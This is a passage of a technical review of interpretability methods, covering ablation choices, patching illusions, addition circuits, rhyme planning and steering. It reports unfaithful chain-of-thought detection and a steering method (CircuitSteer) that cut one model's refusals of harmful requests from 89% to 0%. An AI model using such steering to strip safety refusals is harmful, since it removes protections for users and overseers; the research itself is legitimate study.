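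*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows how the choice of ablation method can change the circuit, using a small transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program calculates the share of characters so far that are x's. One attention head uses the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge that carries it belongs in the circuit, whereas resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms that relied on resampled values against the edges needed under zero ablation, and the algorithms had seemed to miss part of the circuit. All three perfectly recovered the edges needed under resampling.

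Later tests suggest that the type of ablation matters most when researchers replace nearly everything. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components that a tracing method found gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resampling ablation. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resampling. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that two circuits found with values from corrupted prompts scored 0.00 under mean ablation, although another circuit for the same task, in a different model, scored 0.92.

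The effect also varies between models. Arad and colleagues scored how far IOI circuits depart from the full model's behavior, where 0 is ideal. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.29 with averages and 0.03 with values from corrupted prompts. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were 0.18 and 0.15. The evaluation itself used values from corrupted prompts, which favors circuits found the same way.

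Researchers can choose the ablation to suit the question. Zero ablation is appropriate for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that takes this decision as given. Researchers can also repeat their main experiments with a second kind of ablation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does. Better tools could avoid values that put the model in an abnormal state, but researchers would still have to choose what replaces the removed part, because that choice defines what "without this part" means.

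### The subspace illusion

Patching can also make a network do something it never does by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. In a version of their example, the units are

a = x, b = 0, c = x

and the output is 2b + c. Unit a has no connection to the output, and b is always 0, so c does all the work. Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, and patch different parts of the hidden state.

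| Patched from the source | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a and b, completely | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The direction a − b | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Patching a direction replaces only the part of the state that lies along it. The source differs from the base by 2 in a and by 0 in b, and patching along a + b splits that difference equally between the two units. This sets b to 1, a value it never has on a real input, and the output becomes 3. A researcher who saw only this row might conclude that the network stores x in the direction a + b and uses it there.

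Makelov and co-authors recommend removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching what is left. In the example, that means patching b alone, which has no effect because b is 0 in both runs. They also suggest checking how much the activations vary along each part of the direction, since they will hardly vary along a dormant part.

Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors disputed the word "illusion" in a reply. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Wu's group would treat well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network. This view has some merit, because a backup head can also be dormant and still be real. But a backup becomes active when another part fails, while b in the three-unit network becomes active only if someone writes a value into it. The direction a + b shows what someone can make the network do, but it doesn't explain how the network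 gets its answers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. For units a and b, the two directions change the output by +2 and −2, and fully patching both units leaves it unchanged.

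Distributed alignment search often finds such parts. On one sentiment task in six small models, the directions it learned just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of changing the entire input. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of changing the entire input instead. At some places earlier in the network, learned directions had an effect although patching the whole state had no significant one. They did this largely by changing where later heads attended.

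The comparison misses some cases. If the researcher patches a, b and c together, the output is 3, the same as for the direction a + b, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. Removing the disconnected unit would still expose the problem. Restricting the search to linear maps, a common response to the worry about flexible alignment maps, doesn't prevent the problem, because a single linear direction is enough to cause it here. Excess effects are a limitation of current tools, and a different training objective already removes most of them. Whether a dormant pathway should count as part of an explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

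### Averages that hide failures

The 2022 IOI circuit scores well on average, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that its faithfulness varied greatly between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Some extreme scores may only reflect division by a small number, as with the sample-wise variance that Wu and colleagues studied.

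The circuit scored consistently higher when the subject was the first name in the sentence than when the indirect object was. The ACC++ traces of GPT-2 small also cluster by which name comes first, so the circuit's average score probably combines a good account of one mechanism with a poorer account of another.

The simplest way to reveal hidden failures is to report the spread of scores and the worst cases, and to score each group of sentences separately. Researchers can also compute edge scores on many random samples of the prompts and drop edges that help on some samples and hurt on others, as one method compared by Arad and colleagues does. Researchers can check a general claim on one sentence at a time, so failures are hidden by how they summarize their tests, not by the kind of explanation.

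## Cases where the methods describe the same behaviour differently

Researchers have used several methods to explain how language models add two numbers, choose a rhyme, and name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Two accounts of the same network can disagree only because of the methods or how people interpret the results, but accounts of different networks may also disagree because the networks work differently.

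### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the graph, features at each number detect its last digit, its exact value and its approximate size. On one path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. On another, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. A third path estimates the sum with medium precision. The paths combine to produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

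Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, lookup table features, because they work like entries in a table of sums. The network needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature's total input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, so

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

If a feature meant to detect a sum of 5 read the two numbers directly, it would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. To fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input must be above the threshold for both. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total as those two, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too.

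The researchers tested the graph as they had the acronym graph, by reversing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is still in the nineties. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 would fit the model having used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would fit 6 + 6. The better evidence is that the paths could be disturbed separately, as suppressing the approximate features at either number did not affect the last-digit path.

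### From one sum to all of them

One run can't show whether the "6 and 9" feature responds to last digits in general or only to a few sums like this one. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature they drew an operand plot, a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, coloured by how active the feature was. The plot fully describes when the feature fires on these sums. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal lines, and one that depends on both last digits produces regularly spaced points.

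They also examined the virtual weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. A virtual weight is the part of a connection that is the same on every prompt. Most connections made sense. Features for one number fed lookup features, which fed features for the sum.

The trace shows which features contributed to the answer 95, the plots show what each feature responds to, and the weights show that the same kinds of connection exist for other sums. The plots and weights don't conflict with the trace, but they add information that it doesn't contain.

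The "6 and 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found it active on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

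When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its output described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the original answer again in this conversation and found the same kinds of feature as before, so they reject that description. Here the model's description and the graph do contradict each other, and the interventions support the graph.

### A bag of heuristics or a clock

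Two other studies of addition used patching instead of tracing. Both included the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their conclusions can be compared on the same networks.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied all four basic operations. They patched in activations from an unrelated calculation, for example "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =". The important parts were the first MLP layer, a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the middle and late MLP layers. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when all other activations were held at their averages.

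In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues then removed the neurons for one pattern at a time and compared the effect on calculations that fit the pattern and those that don't. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each add a little to the right number's score, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

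Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They fitted the activations for a number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives the number a position on a dial with T marks. Combining a dial with the straight line for a gives a helix. On a dial, adding two numbers means adding their angles, which is why researchers call this the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, two of the dials work like this:

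| Dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marks | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | 5 |
| 100 marks | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The dial with 100 marks gives the whole answer, but its marks are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would produce a neighbouring number. The dial with 10 marks gives only the last digit, but its marks are 36° apart. The two dials resemble the approximate and last-digit paths in Haiku.

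To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum, then ran it again with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activation at that number with its value from the first run, or with an approximation of it. The table shows the largest rise this caused at any layer in the logit of the original sum's answer.

| What they patched in | Rise in logit |
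|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, so they are a demanding comparison for the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which suggests that a helix with nine adjustable quantities cannot fit arbitrary data. But the principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the helix may be only part of how the model represents numbers.

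In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, a group of middle MLP layers builds a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. As in the heuristics study, few neurons mattered. The model still got 80% of the sums right when all but 1% of the neurons were held at their averages.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the difference is in the unit of description. A neuron that fires when the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in the first account and a reading of the dial with 10 marks in the second, and both descriptions can be true.

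The two accounts disagree about how the neurons work together. On the clock account, the middle layers build one representation of the sum that all the later layers use. On the heuristics account, the rules are largely independent and their order doesn't matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some direct evidence for a shared representation. At some layers, the nine-part helix for the sum captured the activations at the last position better than 27 principal components did.

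But they could not find the calculation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Since they have not identified that step, a set of heuristics could be putting the sum in the right place on the helix. The clock would then describe the result of the calculation better than the calculation itself. They also accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses together, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B.

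The choice of corrupted prompts may have widened the gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed only the first number, so their patching measures no effect for parts that respond only to the second number or to the plus sign. Nikankin and colleagues changed both numbers and sometimes the operation.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly favour the heuristics account. The features they found in Haiku are rules of this kind, and almost none represents the full answer before the last layers. They consider the clock account complementary, since dials of different sizes are more and less precise versions of the same idea, but some important features don't fit it. One responds to numbers that begin with 95, which no combination of a few dials describes well. However, their evidence comes from a different model, so it can't establish what GPT-J does.

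An experiment on GPT-J could separate the accounts further. After the middle layers have built the last-digit dial for the sum, researchers would change only that dial, say from 5 to 6. Suppose the later neurons for sums ending in 5 then became inactive, those for sums ending in 6 became active, and the answer changed from 95 to 96. The heuristics would then be using a shared representation, and the two accounts would describe different stages of one process. If the answer stayed at 95, the later neurons would be getting the last digit from somewhere else.

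### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to show improvisation, in which the model would not look for a word that rhymed and made sense until it reached the end of the line.

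The researchers then changed the features at that position. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, with different words leading up to the rhyme. The graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line, also contained the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. In one poem, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one position at a time, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, they added features for a new word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

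These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight about a quarter of the time across all kinds of prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

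1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Finding information about a future word doesn't alone meet either condition. A classifier could predict the next several outputs of a model that always continues "0, 2, 4, 6", even though continuing the sequence requires no planning.

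They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". The next two chose "an" some of the time, and the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

In the larger models, features for the planned word influenced the choice between "a" and "an". Removing these features made a correct "an" less likely. In the 4B and 8B models, multiplying them by five on sentences the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely. In another task, the smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but didn't use this to choose the verb, and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

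### Rhymes in smaller models

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had each model write the second. Qwen-3 14B produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs usually showed a different process from Haiku's. The model began the second line with little planning. Late in that line, features for "near the end of a line" directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were active.

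Researchers tested forward planning by suppressing the original rhyme's sound features at the end of the first line and adding those of another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is a fair success rate given that they rhyme only 60% of the time without intervention.

The test for backward planning compared two versions of the second line, both without the last word. The model had written one normally and the other under the influence of the new rhyme. If it had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the other version, it should have been more likely to finish that version with the new sound, but it was about equally likely to do so with either. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14B model does little backward planning in couplets, but they found a few features that helped prepare for short phrases, such as "in the night", and these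 were more effective in larger models.

The two studies examined different models, so their results don't contradict each other. Both used transcoder graphs and interventions, and Ameisen worked on both, so a difference in general method is unlikely to explain why the results differ. Model size may explain it, since planning in Qwen-3 increased with size, although differences in training could matter too.

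The standard of evidence also differs. Lindsey and colleagues showed that Haiku plans in some of its poems, while Hanna and Ameisen measured how often planning happens over a large set. A model that plans in only a handful of poems could pass the first test and still do poorly on the second. Running the comparison of second lines on Haiku would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

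A model that completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both in Haiku. In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" runs alongside this path.

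Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found on a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would still have answered "Austin".

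*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses ACC++, the method that explains why each head attended where it did, to trace nearly the same prompt in Gemma-2 2B. The model recognises Dallas as a city. Later, at the last word, "is", an MLP layer adds a signal that makes one attention head look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence, where later components reinforce it. The description contains no step for Texas.

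Attribution graphs of Gemma-2 2B suggest that it reasons in two steps, as Haiku does, although a comparison of this trace with Haiku's graph might suggest that the smaller model retrieves a memorised pair. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to describe and group the features in graphs for 100 questions of this kind, half about US states and half about countries. The groups included one for the state or country in 97 cases. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand. In two, the language model had missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

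The language model's input included each question and Gemma's most likely answers, which made it easy to guess which step to look for. The same procedure gave labels too coarse to reveal the known structure of arithmetic graphs. Finding a Texas feature also doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, since the word "Dallas" might activate it anyway.

Patel and colleagues therefore changed the activations of the groups they had found. Suppressing the intermediate group generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability. This was true whether Gemma had answered the question correctly or not, so a model can have the intermediate step and still fail to produce the capital.

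Birardi and Paulo swapped one state for another in the same model, and their findings fit these results. But the swaps may also have involved the city and capital features, so they don't isolate the state. Patel and colleagues' interventions do isolate it, but they tested whether the state features influence the answer, not whether swapping them produces a specific new answer.

The ACC++ trace probably misses the Texas step because ACC++ doesn't follow what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. The words "capital" and "state" come before "Dallas", so MLP layers at "Dallas" could already have worked out both Texas and Austin by the time the head attends there. The head would then move the finished answer, as the trace shows. Researchers could check this by replacing the Texas features at "Dallas" with California features and seeing whether the same head moves "Sacramento" instead.

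### Differences of scope, of unit and of fact

The table sorts the main comparisons by what separates the accounts.

| Accounts | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of 36 + 59 and plots of all 10,000 sums | Same (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Scope |
| Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 and its own description | Same | Contradiction, which the interventions resolve in favour of the graph |
| Heuristics and clock | Same (GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B) | Mostly unit, with an unresolved contradiction over how the neurons work together |
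| Rhyme planning in Haiku and in Qwen-3 | Different | Scope, and possibly the models themselves |
| Attribution graphs and ACC++ on the Dallas prompt | Same (Gemma-2 2B) | Unit, unless someone takes the ACC++ trace to rule out a Texas step |

Accounts that differ in scope contradict each other only when someone generalises too far, for example by claiming that all language models plan their rhymes. Accounts that differ in unit are harder to judge, because different terms can describe the same process or hide a disagreement about it. The accounts disagree if they predict different results for some intervention. "Heuristic" and "dial" can both describe one neuron, but the two accounts may predict different answers when someone changes the representation of the sum.

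In several of these cases, the dispute is over a claim that something is absent, such as an algorithm for addition or a step for Texas. These methods are much better at showing that a part is present and has an effect than that it is absent. A part may be missing from an explanation because the network doesn't have it, because the method doesn't cover that kind of component, or because the chosen inputs didn't reveal it. Hanna and Ameisen's negative result on backward planning is more convincing than most because they detected planning in the same study, in the simpler task with "a" and "an". But the couplets required a different test, which might miss planning that affects only part of a line.

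## Which kind of explanation predicts and controls behaviour better

Researchers can test two of the three senses of "informative", prediction and control, by using an explanation to forecast what a model will do on new inputs or to change its behaviour, and then checking the result. Most of these studies compare one type of explanation with methods that don't explain anything, such as measuring the model's confidence.

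### Consistent circuits and accuracy

A model that has learned a general method for a task should use much the same circuit on every version of it. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measure. The first step is to divide a task into subtasks and score every edge on each one:

edge score = average of L with the edge ablated − average of L in the intact model

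Here L measures performance. The full list of scores is called a soft circuit because it ranks all the edges instead of keeping some and discarding the rest. Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between the soft circuits of different subtasks. For example, if three edges score 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2 on one subtask and 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1 on another, the correlation is 1 because the order is the same. If they score 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 on a third subtask, its correlation with the first is −1.

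Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. Linking subtasks whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers does not change the answer. On 1,000 problems per subtask, the model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

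The second task was to evaluate logical expressions with phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not", but the model used a different circuit when brackets were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. Brackets can change the value of an expression that contains "and" or "or". The model again used different circuits with and without brackets, but its accuracy held up, and Sun regards the difference as appropriate. A change of circuit can therefore be a good or bad sign, and telling which requires understanding the task.

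In the last experiment, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy and circuit stability. However, the five "subtasks" were random portions of one dataset, so the experiment measured how much the circuit varied between samples, as Sun acknowledges. It did not test whether the models used one method for different problems.

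All these results are correlations, and Sun compared circuits with accuracy on the same subtasks. A stronger test would use the circuits for short sums to forecast accuracy on longer ones before measuring it. The forecast would also have to beat a simple extrapolation of the decline in accuracy. Sun did not compare stability with anything derived from single traces.

### Detecting mistakes from traces

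A trace can suggest why a model made a particular mistake. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces a model's wrong answer to a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. The graph attributes the model's preference for that answer mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. The paper concludes that the model had a built-in bias towards the answer and had not misunderstood the logic. Even if this is right, we can't predict from one graph which other problems the model will get wrong.

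In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built an attribution graph for each step. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using these numbers.

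The first two columns of results show how often a randomly chosen wrong step received a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how often the classifier wrongly flags correct steps when it is set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier | Correct steps flagged as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
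| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its activations. Classifiers trained on the activations did little better than guessing, so training alone doesn't explain the graphs' advantage. But on GSM8K, the most realistic of the three tasks, a developer who wanted to catch nearly every error would have to recheck four-fifths of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

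The signs of error were highly specific to the type of task. This limits what the classifier can predict on new tasks and suggests that errors do not share a single recognisable pattern inside the model. In exploratory experiments, changing individual transcoder features corrected some faulty steps, so at least some of the patterns point to causes of the mistakes.

Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, use a different kind of graph to detect false or unsupported statements. Its nodes are tokens and its edges follow attention. They report promising transfer to new datasets.

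These detectors combine the two kinds of explanation. Each graph describes one run, but the rule that links a graph's shape to an error comes from thousands of runs and has to hold on new ones. The detectors' success shows that traces contain information useful for prediction, but not that a person could make the same predictions by reading a single trace.

### Detecting reasoning that the model didn't use

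A model's written reasoning can be correct and still not be how it reached the answer, as when Haiku described carrying the 1. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector for such cases, called CIE-Scorer, and tested it on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. It works in four steps:

1. Select a few tokens in each sentence of the reasoning. The method favours tokens the model was unsure about and tokens whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what the model predicts next.
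2. Trace an attribution graph for these tokens, and use a small neural network to compress it into a vector for the sentence.
3. Make a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations at layer 15.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measure the distance between them. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

People labelled each piece of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares accuracy with that of a language model judge and of Zhao and colleagues' earlier classifier, which ran out of memory on two of the datasets.

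| Dataset | Language model judge | Earlier graph classifier | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 52.9% | Out of memory | 69.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61.1% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 73.7% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 70.2% | Out of memory | 78.0% |

The advantage is smaller on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. On LogicQA, CIE-Scorer got 60.8 and the judge 59.4. The methods may also not have been tested in the same way. On TruthfulQA, the accuracies of all the methods that don't use graphs fit a test of 90 examples, but no number of correct answers out of 90 gives the 78.0% reported for a graph method. The figures for the graph methods must come from a different number of examples or an average over several runs.

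Despite its name, the method only loosely compares what the model computed with what it wrote, because both vectors come from the model's activations. Training also pushes the distance between them down for reasoning labelled faithful and up for reasoning labelled unfaithful. The distance is therefore the output of a trained classifier, and a large value isn't independent evidence that the model computed one thing and wrote another.

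Shen and colleagues tested how well their detector transfers by training it on one dataset, testing it on another, and dividing its F1 score by that of a detector trained on the second dataset. The ratio was 0.91 from TruthfulQA to LogicQA and 1.04 from HLE-Bio to LogicQA, so the second transfer lost nothing. Most ratios involving AQuA were below 0.5. With AQuA as the test set, a ratio of 0.5 would mean an F1 of about 36, slightly below the 37 that random guessing scored. Like the error classifier, this detector works on some new tasks and is useless on others, and nobody can tell which from the graphs alone.

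### Neurons that are sufficient for one output

The closest of these studies to a direct comparison is about control. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, start from one prompt and look for a small set of neurons that keeps the model's output the same when the prompt changes. Their "neurons" are the units in an attribution graph. The search has four steps:

1. Make many versions of the prompt by deleting or replacing words, and trace each one.
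2. For each neuron, take its highest activation on any version and multiply it by 6.5.
3. Starting with the neurons that contribute most on average, fix one neuron at a time at this value, and keep it if the original output then survives on more of the changed prompts.
4. Stop when the output survives on at least 90% of them, then drop any neuron that turns out not to be needed.

Precision is the share of changed prompts on which the output stays the same. Yu and colleagues compared their neurons with the top three, five or ten neurons in the ordinary attribution graph, and multiplied those neurons' activations by a tuned factor too. They tested Gemma-2 2B on judging the sentiment of 1,820 sentences and completing 2,191 factual statements.

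| | Sentiment | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, best set from the graph | 46% | 50% |
| Precision, WASD | 92% | 93% |
| Average number of neurons, WASD | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The neurons that WASD chose also changed less when the researchers added a neutral phrase such as "Note that" before the prompt, although on the sentiment task the top ten neurons from the graph were almost as stable.

This comparison favours WASD, because its search maximises the precision shown in the table, while an attribution graph only measures how much each neuron contributed on one run. The traces also contributed to WASD's result, since they determine which neurons it tries first.

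A more basic problem is that high precision may not mean a neuron explains the original answer. If the original sentence calls a film brilliant and a changed version drops that word, a good model may need to change its answer, but neurons that prevent the change score higher on precision. A single neuron held at 6.5 times its highest activation might force the answer "positive" whatever the sentence contains, even if it had little to do with the original answer. Such a neuron would explain no more than the dormant direction in the three-unit network did. Yu and colleagues warn that too large a multiplier would reduce the method to finding out which output one neuron promotes, but they chose theirs by searching for the highest precision.

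WASD did well on a harder test, controlling the language of the model's output. The researchers used a few Chinese prompts to find neurons that keep the output in Chinese, then fixed these neurons while the model completed English statements. The model switched to Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for prompting and 14.8% for the top five neurons from the attribution graphs. These were new inputs in another language, so the result is better evidence than the precision scores. The attribution graphs' low score also agrees with Birardi and Paulo's swaps of states and capitals, where features chosen by their influence in a graph rarely produced the new answer. The parts that contributed most on one run are evidently a poor choice for controlling other runs.

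### Steering without the exact circuit

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) controls behaviour with structure drawn from many prompts. It uses sparse autoencoder features at several layers, and connects two features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are at least slightly similar. It keeps the 30 connections most specific to a behaviour, such as toxic language, compared with a set of contrast prompts. At each layer, it averages the directions of the features in these connections into a steering vector and subtracts a multiple of that vector from the residual stream.

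CircuitSteer was compared with eight other methods in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, using two datasets for toxic language, one for anger and one for sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's stated opinion. It was the only method that reduced the behaviour while keeping the text acceptably fluent in all eight combinations of model and dataset, although others had larger effects in several of them. In a separate test on harmful requests, CircuitSteer cut Llama's refusals from 89% to 0%, while steering a single layer at the same strength had almost no effect. But perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 13.4 to 35.7, which is 2.7 times its original value. The limit in the main experiments was 1.5 times.

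The researchers then repeated the search in Gemma on two random samples of prompts.

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of connections | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The circuits differed noticeably, but the vectors were nearly the same, and so were the effects on behaviour.

The features that the circuits share account for some of this. If two circuits have the same number of features in a layer, and all the features point in perpendicular directions, the cosine similarity between the circuits' average feature vectors equals the fraction of each circuit's features that also appear in the other. For an overlap of J, that fraction is 2J / (1 + J), which gives about 0.93 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. The toxicity vectors were about as similar as expected from shared features alone. The sycophancy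 vectors were much more similar than that, so the features that changed between samples probably pointed in much the same direction as the ones they replaced.

Steering of this kind therefore needs a direction rather than the exact circuit, and many different sets of features can supply the same direction. If different circuits steer equally well, successful steering can't show which of them the model uses. Saadatinia and colleagues say that their connections only approximate causal influence. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with a random one, toxicity in Gemma still fell by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method, although the random version failed on sycophancy and on both tasks they tried in Llama.

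The choice of contrast prompts mattered more than the choice of connections. When the contrast for toxicity was unrelated web text, the connections' overlap with the original circuit fell to 0.07, but the method kept about 70% of its effect. For sycophancy, unrelated text removed the effect, probably because the original prompts were multiple-choice questions and the method picked up that format instead of the behaviour. Even new contrast prompts of the right kind reduced the effect from 0.070 to 0.014.

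### Repairing a model

A permanent repair is harder because it has to fix future mistakes without causing new ones. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used many wrong answers to find a small set of MLP units whose removal corrects the errors, then retrained only those units' weights. They worked with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

For mathematics, the set covered 1.4% of the units. Retraining it raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on GSM8K and from 75% to 78% on the harder MATH-500. Across all repairs, the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight unrelated benchmarks. Ordinary retraining came within 3 percentage points of the 91% on GSM8K, so most of the gain came from the corrected examples and only a little from choosing which units to retrain.

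Liu and colleagues also report that the effects of these units carry over to rephrased problems. A repair needs to carry over in this way, but a mechanism found on one prompt isn't guaranteed to. The patch that made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong verb forms came from a circuit for a different prompt. Still, an explanation can identify a useful place to intervene and be wrong about what happens there. Silencing one of ADAG's clusters made the model safer, even though the cluster had a reassuring label.

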